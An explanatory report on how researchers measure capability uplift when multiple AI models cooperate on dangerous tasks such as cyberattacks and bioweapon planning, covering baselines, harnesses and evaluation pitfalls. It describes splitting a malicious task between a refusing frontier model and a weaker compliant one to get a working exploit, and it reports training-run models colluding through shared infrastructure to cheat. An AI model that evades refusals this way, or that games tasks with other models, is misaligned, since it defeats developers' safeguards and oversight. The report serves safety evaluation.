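# Capability uplift when several AI models cooperate on a dangerous task

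## Models, harnesses, refusals and tests for dangerous capabilities

AI models that do different parts of one task sometimes complete work that none of them completes alone. Uplift is the increase in what gets completed over a stated baseline. It matters for safety when the task is dangerous, such as a cyberattack, because developers mostly test and safeguard their models one at a time.

In a small example from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked two language models for the same malicious script to attack a web application. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, refused. An older, weaker open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, complied but wrote code that did not work. By combining the two models, the researchers got a correct script without the frontier model producing anything malicious.

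Models can take different roles when they cooperate. A designer works out the plan, method or specification, and an implementer carries it out. An orchestrator has the whole task and decides what to delegate, while a consultant answers separate questions from the orchestrator without having the whole task. In the example above, the weaker model was the orchestrator and the stronger one was its consultant. The models need not run at the same time, since one can use work that another prepared earlier.

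In all these arrangements a person, or an orchestrator working for a person, sets up the cooperation, so misuse doesn't require any model to disobey its user. Collusion, in which models coordinate against the people who run them, is a separate problem. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a recent case in which models in training at OpenAI, accidentally given impossible tasks, used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, though nobody had told them to conduct cyber operations.

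### From model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the many numbers that a developer sets by training. Training has two broad stages. The first produces a base model from a huge body of text. The second, called post-training, turns the base model into one that follows instructions, writes code and declines certain requests.

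People speak loosely of a new generation when a release is clearly more capable than its predecessors. Version numbers are a poor guide to what has changed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.3 followed in August on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A small change in version number can also bring a large gain in ability. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests by the security company XBOW in which OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of software vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%.

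A model by itself can only write text. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that lets it act, and a model running in a harness is called an agent. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back, and the model writes its next step. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or reaches its limit, which evaluators count in tokens (fragments of words).

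Harnesses can also keep notes, check results, split a task into parts and pass a part to another model. Within the loop, a second model is just another tool, so cooperation needs no special machinery. The harness's contribution varies. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared agents on a software-engineering benchmark. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the advantage of the best harnesses over a minimal one at almost 40% in late 2024, with signs that the difference has shrunk since.

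### Refusals and where they stop working

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, usually by rewarding both refusals of those requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By that standard, a model does well when it answers a hard but harmless programming question, regardless of what the user plans to do with the answer. Jones and colleagues see this as a weakness because many malicious tasks combine difficult, harmless parts with easy, harmful ones.

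A company that keeps a model's weights private controls the only interface through which customers can use the model, so it can monitor use, run classifiers that flag dangerous content, ban users and fix weaknesses as they emerge. It can also choose its customers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, first released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders because the model was skilled at building exploits (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

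Publishing a model's weights gives up nearly all of these safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on control over access, and that nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can train the model further and weaken its refusals, which is why AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible".

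Some open-weight models have few refusals to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do serious harm or help someone do it. A high score on a difficult exam is not enough to show this. CSIS proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on who is using the model, because a novice and a state laboratory face different constraints. The relevant measure is therefore marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.

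Evaluators have to test dangerous capabilities using substitutes for the real tasks. AISI uses question sets, long written assignments such as laboratory protocols, simulated networks for agents to attack, and trials that measure how much AI helps human participants. In one of the simulated networks, "The Last Ones", an agent attempts a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

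The choice of substitute can determine a test's result. In one AISI study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. CSIS compares this with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, in which AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing multistage work. Producing a usable design is quite different from finishing the task, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

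Refusals also interfere with these tests. When Jones and colleagues asked for code with a deliberate security flaw, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0% and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B scored 2%. Claude's score reflects refusals and Llama's a lack of skill, but the scores alone don't show this difference. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only version of a model, one without refusal training, to learn what the model could do if its refusals failed. Elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, matters for a similar reason, since a model that scores low after little effort might do better with more. AISI expects its own comparison to slightly understate the capabilities of open-weight models because it did no tuning specific to them.

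Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Under the measure known as pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Where attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds one time in ten thus has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios "at least once". AISI instead gives average success rates over five attempts on its shorter cyber tasks. The same model can look far better when a single success is enough than when results are averaged.

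Pass@k is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry cheaply and can tell when an attempt has worked. It overstates the chances of an attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalties for triggering alerts. Cheap models make retrying attractive. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about seventy DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Claude run.

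However, retrying doesn't help when p is zero. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or had trouble sustaining a long plan. If a model lacks a skill, its hundredth attempt will probably end where the first did, but help from a different model might get it further. So a fair test of cooperation has to give the single model as many attempts as the pair.

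### The release strategy and the gap

Jones and colleagues described the industry's practice in 2024 as a two-part strategy. Developers train their most capable models to refuse harmful requests. Less capable open models have weak refusals that others can remove, which seems tolerable as long as those models cannot carry out complex harmful tasks.

If that holds for every model, then every model passes when tested alone. But a pair may still be unsafe, because the capability can come from one model and the willingness from another. This was the objection in 2024, and it applies even if both halves of the strategy work.

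By late 2026 the second half was doubtful even on its own terms. GLM-5.2 still fitted the old description fairly well. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often completed the early stages of multi-stage attack scenarios but finished none of them. Its successor, GLM-5.3, fits the description less well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, citing its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

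Fasano and colleagues then found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits autonomously, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other groups' capability results agree with theirs. Irregular called GLM-5.3's three completed scenarios the strongest performance it had recorded from an openly available model. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the group used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were already public, at roughly $1,000 each.

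How far the willing models trail depends on the measure used. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the newest estimate for general ability, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

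The lag is longer in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In the summer, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so these figures are not good evidence that the lag has grown.

Estimates of general ability from the spring differ even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, while Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is a lag of about three months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking, though this leaves out anything the leading companies have not released.

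A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in skill. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5 missed 40% of vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. A closed model a few months ahead may therefore still be of considerable help to a willing one. Jones and colleagues found that combinations generally did better as either model improved, which suggests that stronger open-weight models are more useful in combinations as well as more dangerous alone. But a willing model that can finish a task alone has less to gain from help, so cooperation could provide less uplift as these models improve, even though the overall danger increases.

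## What counts as uplift from cooperation

Researchers first measured uplift in people. In a typical study, one group works on a task with a language model and another works with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift is the improvement in the first group's results over the second's. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety tests should measure this directly, because a test of a model by itself cannot show how much more harm a person could do with it. They express uplift as a ratio,

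U = HAI / H,

where HAI is how well people perform with the model and H is how well they perform without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled performance.

Other organisations use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and recommends deriving it from an explicit threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they already have.

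A ratio can also mislead when the baseline is low. Going from 1 success in 100 to 3 gives a higher U than going from 30 to 60. If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has made an incapable person dangerous, but a single success can produce it, for example when none of 20 unassisted people succeed and one of 20 assisted people does.

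The size of a published uplift ratio also depends on whether it compares probabilities or odds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with several models were 4.16 times as accurate on hard biology problems as novices with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with the models, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The 4.16 figure is probably a ratio of odds, because the paper labels the interval around it as an odds ratio and odds rise faster than probabilities.

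Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, a researcher can't tell a useful collaboration from a person who simply passes on the model's answer. For this they define a synergy ratio,

S = HAI / max(H, AI),

which is above 1 only if the combination beats both the person alone and the model alone.

U can show a gain while S shows a loss. On one molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models helped the novices, but assisted novices scored 0.253 and models working alone scored 0.492, so S was about 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, assisted novices scored higher than the best model alone (0.278 versus 0.211).

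The same three conditions work for a pair of models. One model takes the person's place, the other helps it, and the researcher runs each alone and then both together. With people, the person working alone is a fairly obvious baseline, since the person was there before the model. But an attacker with two models could do several things other than make them cooperate, and the measured uplift depends on which of these the researcher chooses as the baseline.

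### Six baselines

| Baseline for the pair | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The weaker model alone | How much does the weaker model gain from all the help it gets? |
| The best single member | Does the pair do better than its better model would alone? |
| The same harness without the partner | How much of the gain comes from the partner, and how much from the tools, notes and checks around it? |
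| One model doing all the divided parts | Does the second model matter, or only the division of the task? |
| Either model succeeding separately | Does cooperation complete more than running both models and keeping whatever works? |
| Equal spending on one model | Would the same budget have achieved as much with one model? |

The weaker model alone is the baseline closest to an unassisted person, and it usually produces the largest measured uplift. It is the right baseline for an attacker who would otherwise have only that model. However, uplift over this baseline is weak evidence that the weaker model contributed anything, because the stronger one might have done the whole task.

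Comparing the pair with its best single member deals with that problem, but refusals complicate the comparison. If the stronger model refuses a harmful task, the researcher can count the refusal as a failure, as Zhang and colleagues did on one of their virology tests. The baseline is then the most that an attacker could get from one model. The researcher can instead use a helpful-only version, which makes the baseline the most that either model can do. If a pair beats the first baseline but falls short of the second, cooperation has given the attacker something new without creating an ability that no single model had.

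Researchers often build a better harness for a pair of models than they would for a single model, so the harness needs its own baseline. Suppose a weaker model solves 30 of 100 tasks in a minimal harness, 38 in the pair's harness with the partner disconnected, and 45 with the partner connected. The partner then accounts for only 7 of the 15 extra tasks.

Dividing a task may help even if one model does every part. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model that took each role in turn did about as well as a team of copies of itself on seven benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and travel planning. This is expected, since a copy with the same instructions and history produces the same text, apart from chance. In a pilot, a single model also matched one workflow that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both are small models, so the pilot is weak evidence about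 pairs that differ greatly in ability.

When one model designs and another implements, this baseline has two versions. In the first, the designer carries out its own design. If it does as well as the pair, the implementer adds nothing except perhaps a lower price or a willingness to do the work. In the second, the implementer works from a design of its own, and if it does as well as the pair, it didn't need the designer.

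A baseline with equal compute is the hardest to set up fairly. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes judging a team of agents against the best single agent given the same total compute. That total includes communication, because one agent has to write each message and another has to read it.

Token use should be matched on each task, because a team matched only on average could use more tokens on the tasks where extra effort helps and fewer on the rest. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) therefore limits the total tokens a system can generate on each task, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents. The earlier study it re-examines matched only the average number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, and the team averaged 27.7 turns to the single agent's 7.2.

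Results under equal budgets differ. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked steps. Its theoretical explanation is that each handover can lose information about the task but cannot add any. That argument is convincing for copies of one model, but a different model may know something the first does not.

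*EvoMAS* (2026), which describes a system for designing teams of agents by evolutionary search, reports the opposite result on a software-engineering benchmark. Its team solved 42.7% of the tasks with 29 million tokens. A single agent running the same model solved 33.6% when the researchers reran it until it had used as many tokens, and 37.8% when they picked the best of ten runs, which used 40 million tokens. So a single agent can stop improving well before it uses up its token budget.

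When the two models differ in price, a baseline matched on tokens also differs from one matched on spending. For Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two baselines differ by a factor of about seventy.

### Running both models separately

Suppose a newer model solves 60 of 100 tasks, an older one solves 30, and the two working together solve 70. The pair solves 40 more tasks than the older model and 10 more than the newer one. But an attacker could also run the two models separately and keep whatever works. If their successes are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so at least one succeeds on 72 tasks. The cooperating pair solves 2 fewer tasks than that, so it shows no gain from cooperation against this baseline.

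The figure of 72 depends on how much the two sets of solved tasks overlap:

either model succeeds = 60 + 30 − tasks that both solve.

If the models' successes are independent, they overlap on 18 tasks. If the newer model solves every task the older one does, the overlap is 30 and the baseline falls to 60, so the pair's 70 successes would include at least 10 tasks that neither model solved alone. If the models solve entirely different tasks, the baseline rises to 90.

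Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, so assuming independent failures usually sets the baseline too high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agreed even when both were wrong, especially if they were accurate or shared characteristics such as a developer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. The 5.2% figure represents just 17 problems, but the result suggests that researchers should count shared failures task by task instead of calculating them from average scores.

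Chen also shows that this baseline limits any method that picks one of the models' answers. If every model fails on a share β of the tasks, such a method can be right on at most 1 − β of them. The limit applies to voting and to routing, where software chooses which model handles each question. It doesn't apply when two models divide a task, because together they may produce a result that neither would have produced alone, such as the malicious script that Jones and colleagues got by combining two models.

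The baseline also assumes that someone can recognise a success. An attacker can usually run a program to see whether it works, but many questions have no such check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, which makes a wrong majority look convincing. For tasks without a reliable check, counting a success whenever any model is right therefore overstates what an attacker could achieve by running the models separately.

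Even a correct total can hide a dangerous gain. In the earlier example, the cooperating pair solves 70 tasks and separate runs solve 72. The pair's 70 might include 62 of those 72, plus 8 that neither model solved alone. For an ordinary product, losing ten tasks to gain eight would make cooperation a poor choice. But an attacker can still run the models separately on the ten lost tasks, and so can solve 80 in total.

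### The share of a gap

Cooperation can also matter when the pair does worse than its best member could. Suppose that the newer model refuses all 100 tasks when asked directly, although its helpful-only version solves 60. The older model solves 30 alone and 45 with the newer one's help. Gap recovered expresses this improvement as a share of the difference between the two models:

gap recovered = (pair − weak) / (strong − weak) = (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 50%.

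*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the formula to Burns and colleagues (2023), who devised it for a different problem. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measured how close its performance came to that of the same model trained on correct answers. For cooperating models, the formula gives the share of the stronger model's advantage that the attacker gains despite that model's refusals.

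The scores for the weaker model alone, the weaker model with its partner, and the stronger model alone should all come from the same harness. If the harness alone raises the weaker model's score from 30 to 38 tasks and the stronger model's score stays at 60, then a score of 45 with the partner means the partner has recovered 7 of the 22 tasks in the gap, or 32%.

The formula is unreliable when the two models' scores are close. With scores of 58 and 60, one extra task is half the gap. The result is meaningless when the weaker model scores higher, as on a commonsense test in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), where the weak model scored 0.894 and the strong one 0.891. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) used plain accuracy for its detailed results because differences between weak models in the gap recovered were not informative.

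The share of the gap recovered is easy to mistake for a success rate. In the example above the two are close, at 50% and 45%. But if the weaker model solves 2 out of 100 tasks, the stronger one 10 and the pair 6, the pair has also recovered half the gap, with a success rate of only 6%.

The difference matters more when researchers calculate the share only on tasks that the stronger model solves and the weaker one fails, because such a set can show gains but no losses. Suppose the newer model solves 60 tasks, including all 30 that the older model solves, which leaves 30 tasks in the gap. If the pair solves 15 of these, the researchers report 50%. But the pair might also fail 10 tasks that the older model solves alone, perhaps because the exchange with its partner distracted it. The pair would then solve 35 of all 100 tasks, which recovers 17% of the gap.

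### Failed tasks that succeed on a retry

Selecting tasks that a model has failed causes a further error, even if the researchers do everything else correctly. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time. It fails three independent attempts with probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, and a researcher who sees three failures might conclude that the model can't do the task. But three more attempts without any help would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.729 = 27.1%.

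With 100 such tasks, about 73 would be labeled "unsolved" after the first round, and the model would solve about 20 of those on its own in the second. If a partner joins in the second round, the researcher will credit the partner with those 20 successes even if it contributed nothing. This is an example of regression to the mean. The model failed some of the "unsolved" tasks through bad luck rather than lack of ability, so it can solve them on another attempt.

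The size of the error depends on the tasks. If the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, only 3% of the selected tasks succeed in the second round. If the chance is 30%, fewer tasks fail three times, but 66% of those that do will succeed later. The error is therefore fairly small for nearly impossible tasks and large for tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which is also where a researcher would most expect help to make a difference.

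*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), a cyber experiment, selected tasks after up to three failures and then allowed up to three assisted attempts. Chance may explain some of the recovered tasks. Giving the unaided model another three attempts at the selected tasks would remove this error, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

### Pass-or-fail tasks and scored text

Many hacking tests have a definite result, because an exploit either works or does not. Tests of biological or chemical misuse usually produce a written answer or plan, which experts or another model score against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

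A rubric adds up points, while a real project usually needs every essential step to work. If a plan has five essential steps worth 20 points each, and a model brings four to full marks but the last remains impossible, the plan scores 80 but cannot succeed. Even if each step has an independent 80% chance of working, all five work only 33% of the time.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to substance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, responses written with AI help were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. A second model that only tidies and extends a plan could raise the plan's score without improving any step.

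Ratios of scores need particular care, because 2.5 times as many points doesn't mean 2.5 times the chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that ratios allow comparison between studies that use different measures, and they list an Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.5 on draft plans for acquiring bioweapons. A different rubric for the same plans could produce a different ratio.

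A plan that experts rate highly may still add little to what people can already do. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release model with 527 non-experts, who wrote chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack plans with or without its help. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model judged the instruction in 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans to be at expert level, depending on the domain. The chemical plans had the highest share, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over public tools. After the developers added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

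To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revisions of existing ones. Gupta and colleagues also applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against strict corrections in this field, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. The negative results in the other three domains are limited reassurance because the bar was so high. The positive result is also limited, because nobody carried out the plans and the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

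The laboratory trial of 153 novices that CSIS cites did measure physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). But the group with AI models completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps at a higher rate. A rubric that awarded points for each step would have favoured that group, even though slightly fewer of its members completed the core sequence.

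The intermediate steps may still matter, because someone who gets further might finish with more time. With only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

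## Gains from the harness, from copies and from mixing models

A team of different models can beat a single model because it runs in a better harness, because several agents share the work, or because its members have different abilities. Studies often report these gains as a single total. Separating them matters for safety because anyone with one willing model can get the first two by improving its harness or running several copies of it. A developer can measure those two gains by testing that model thoroughly, but the gain from mixing models appears only when someone tests the models together.

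### What a harness contributes

Very small models fail often enough to show what each part of a harness does. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared five harnesses, including their own, Mingbird, on 18 tasks in which an agent had to produce files, such as a cleaned dataset. They used four open-weight models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card.

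Tools determine which actions a model can take and how easily it can get them wrong. The harness pi has no tool for listing a directory, so a model has to type a command. On one task the smallest model got the command wrong and issued it 274 times, until the error messages filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Mingbird has a directory-listing tool, and the same model scored 0.786 out of 1 on the task there.

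Stored state is what the harness keeps from earlier steps. Keeping everything is simple but can overfill the context window. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran agents on difficult software repairs. Qwen3.8-27B overran its window in 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that never shortens the history. It did so in at most one attempt in Claude Code and OpenCode, which condense a long history. But most of the 11 attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so condensing the history kept runs going but made few more of them succeed.

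Checks compare a model's claim to have finished with the actual result. Of 357 usable runs in Wang and Huang's comparison, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the work were complete. Mingbird runs six checks before marking a task as finished. Switching off all six lowered the average score by only 0.08 and 0.12 for the two smallest models and made almost no difference for the larger two. None of these changes was statistically significant. A check can detect a missing file, but it helps only if the model is able to produce that file.

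Retries help when the next attempt differs from the last. Mingbird blocks a tool call that a model keeps repeating. Without this rule, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411, though the size of the drop is uncertain because this model's scores vary greatly between runs. On eight tasks, the model produced some of the required files with the rule but none without it, and no task showed the reverse. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) adds that models start almost all repairs themselves, so success often depends on whether the harness returns an error in a form the model can use.

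Hacking agents benefit from several of these parts too. Researchers often test them on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent that gained 2.1% from interactive tools and 6.2% from worked examples in its instructions. It solved 13.5% of one set of challenges, more than three times the previous best.

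### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

A stronger model might need its harness less, because it makes fewer of the errors that a harness catches. AISI's signs of a shrinking harness advantage in software engineering fit this idea. Wang and Huang's comparison, from November 2026, looks like a direct test. These are the average scores, with 1 as the maximum:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-SWE-agent |
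|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.372 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.150 |

Mingbird's lead over its best competitor falls from 0.48 with the smallest model to 0.08 with the largest, but the gap between the best and worst harness rises from 0.65 to 0.82. Whether the choice of harness matters less with larger models therefore depends on which harnesses are compared.

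Neither trend is reliable. Three of the four models usually failed to produce the reply format that mini-SWE-agent requires, so scores with that harness stayed near zero while scores with the best harness improved. With the largest model, Mingbird and goose both had perfect scores on 8 of the 18 tasks, so those tasks could not show a difference between them. The model with 3.7 billion parameters also comes from a different family than the others. Wang and Huang conclude that four model sizes cannot settle the question.

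The scores are also unstable. Mingbird scored 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 with the smallest model in three measurements of the same setup, although its lead over goose held up in a repeat. Wang and Huang designed Mingbird for small models, so its lead is not surprising.

Liu and Han tested seven much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses. They also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

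All three harnesses are finished products, so this shows that good harnesses perform about equally well with such a model. A poor one can still greatly reduce performance. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness solved 19.1% of tasks with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Averages also hide some large effects in particular combinations of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not let a model continue a reply that has hit the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared harnesses associated with particular models against a common harness on 570 cases. It found a gain of 4.4 points for DeepSeek, a loss of 6.8 points for GLM and no clear difference for three other models.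 According to *When Agents Fail* (2026), changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark.

The gain from a harness probably depends as much on the kind of task as on the strength of the model. Wang and Huang cite a comparison of ten models in which stronger models gained less from the harness on software repairs but more on open-ended programming. In another study they cite, the most capable of five models gained the most on harder questions. The gain seems to shrink on tasks that models have almost mastered and to persist on difficult, open-ended ones. Multi-stage cyberattacks are difficult and open-ended, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the harness no longer helps there.

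Harnesses also differ in token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates with the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. A more efficient harness therefore gives an attacker more attempts for the same money.

### Several copies of one model

Copies of a model add no knowledge, but they can work in parallel, and each can concentrate on one part of a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured when this helps. The first version of the study tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, a total of 180 configurations. A revised version adds two benchmarks and covers 260 configurations.

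One of the five arrangements is a single agent, and the other four are teams. The table shows how much better or worse than the single agent each kind of team did on two of the benchmarks.

| Team | How the agents work | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each works alone, and a final step joins their outputs | +57% | −70.0% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns work and checks the results | +80.8% | −50.3% |
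| Decentralized | All agents exchange messages and settle on an answer | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also message each other | +73.1% | −39.1% |

The first version gave the largest gain as 80.9%, a figure that *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) quotes. In absolute terms, central coordination raised the score on financial analysis by 28 points, from 34.9% to 63.1%.

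The financial questions are easy to divide among copies. One copy can read regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can assess the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team had separate agents look up the recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Because teams and single agents had the same overall budget, the messages between agents used up tokens that the task needed.

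Teams gained less on the other benchmarks. The best teams improved web browsing by 9.2% and office tasks by 5.6%, but every kind of team did worse than one agent at software repair. Central coordination reduced success by 19.2% on a set of command-line tasks that includes security work. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

Larger teams also need many more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

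turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, roughly 22 times as many as a single agent took. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has too little left for its own work. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven and got worse with nine.

The best-supported pattern in the study is that copies stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The gain from copies on any one task should therefore shrink as models improve. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models will have passed 45% on more tasks. Copies may still help on tasks where a single agent rarely succeeds, which are often the ones that matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

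Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centrally coordinated teams, where an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens used in each run. Measured in failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On average, independent teams failed 63% of tasks, single agents 53.4% and centrally coordinated teams 53.7%. The amplification factor by itself did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

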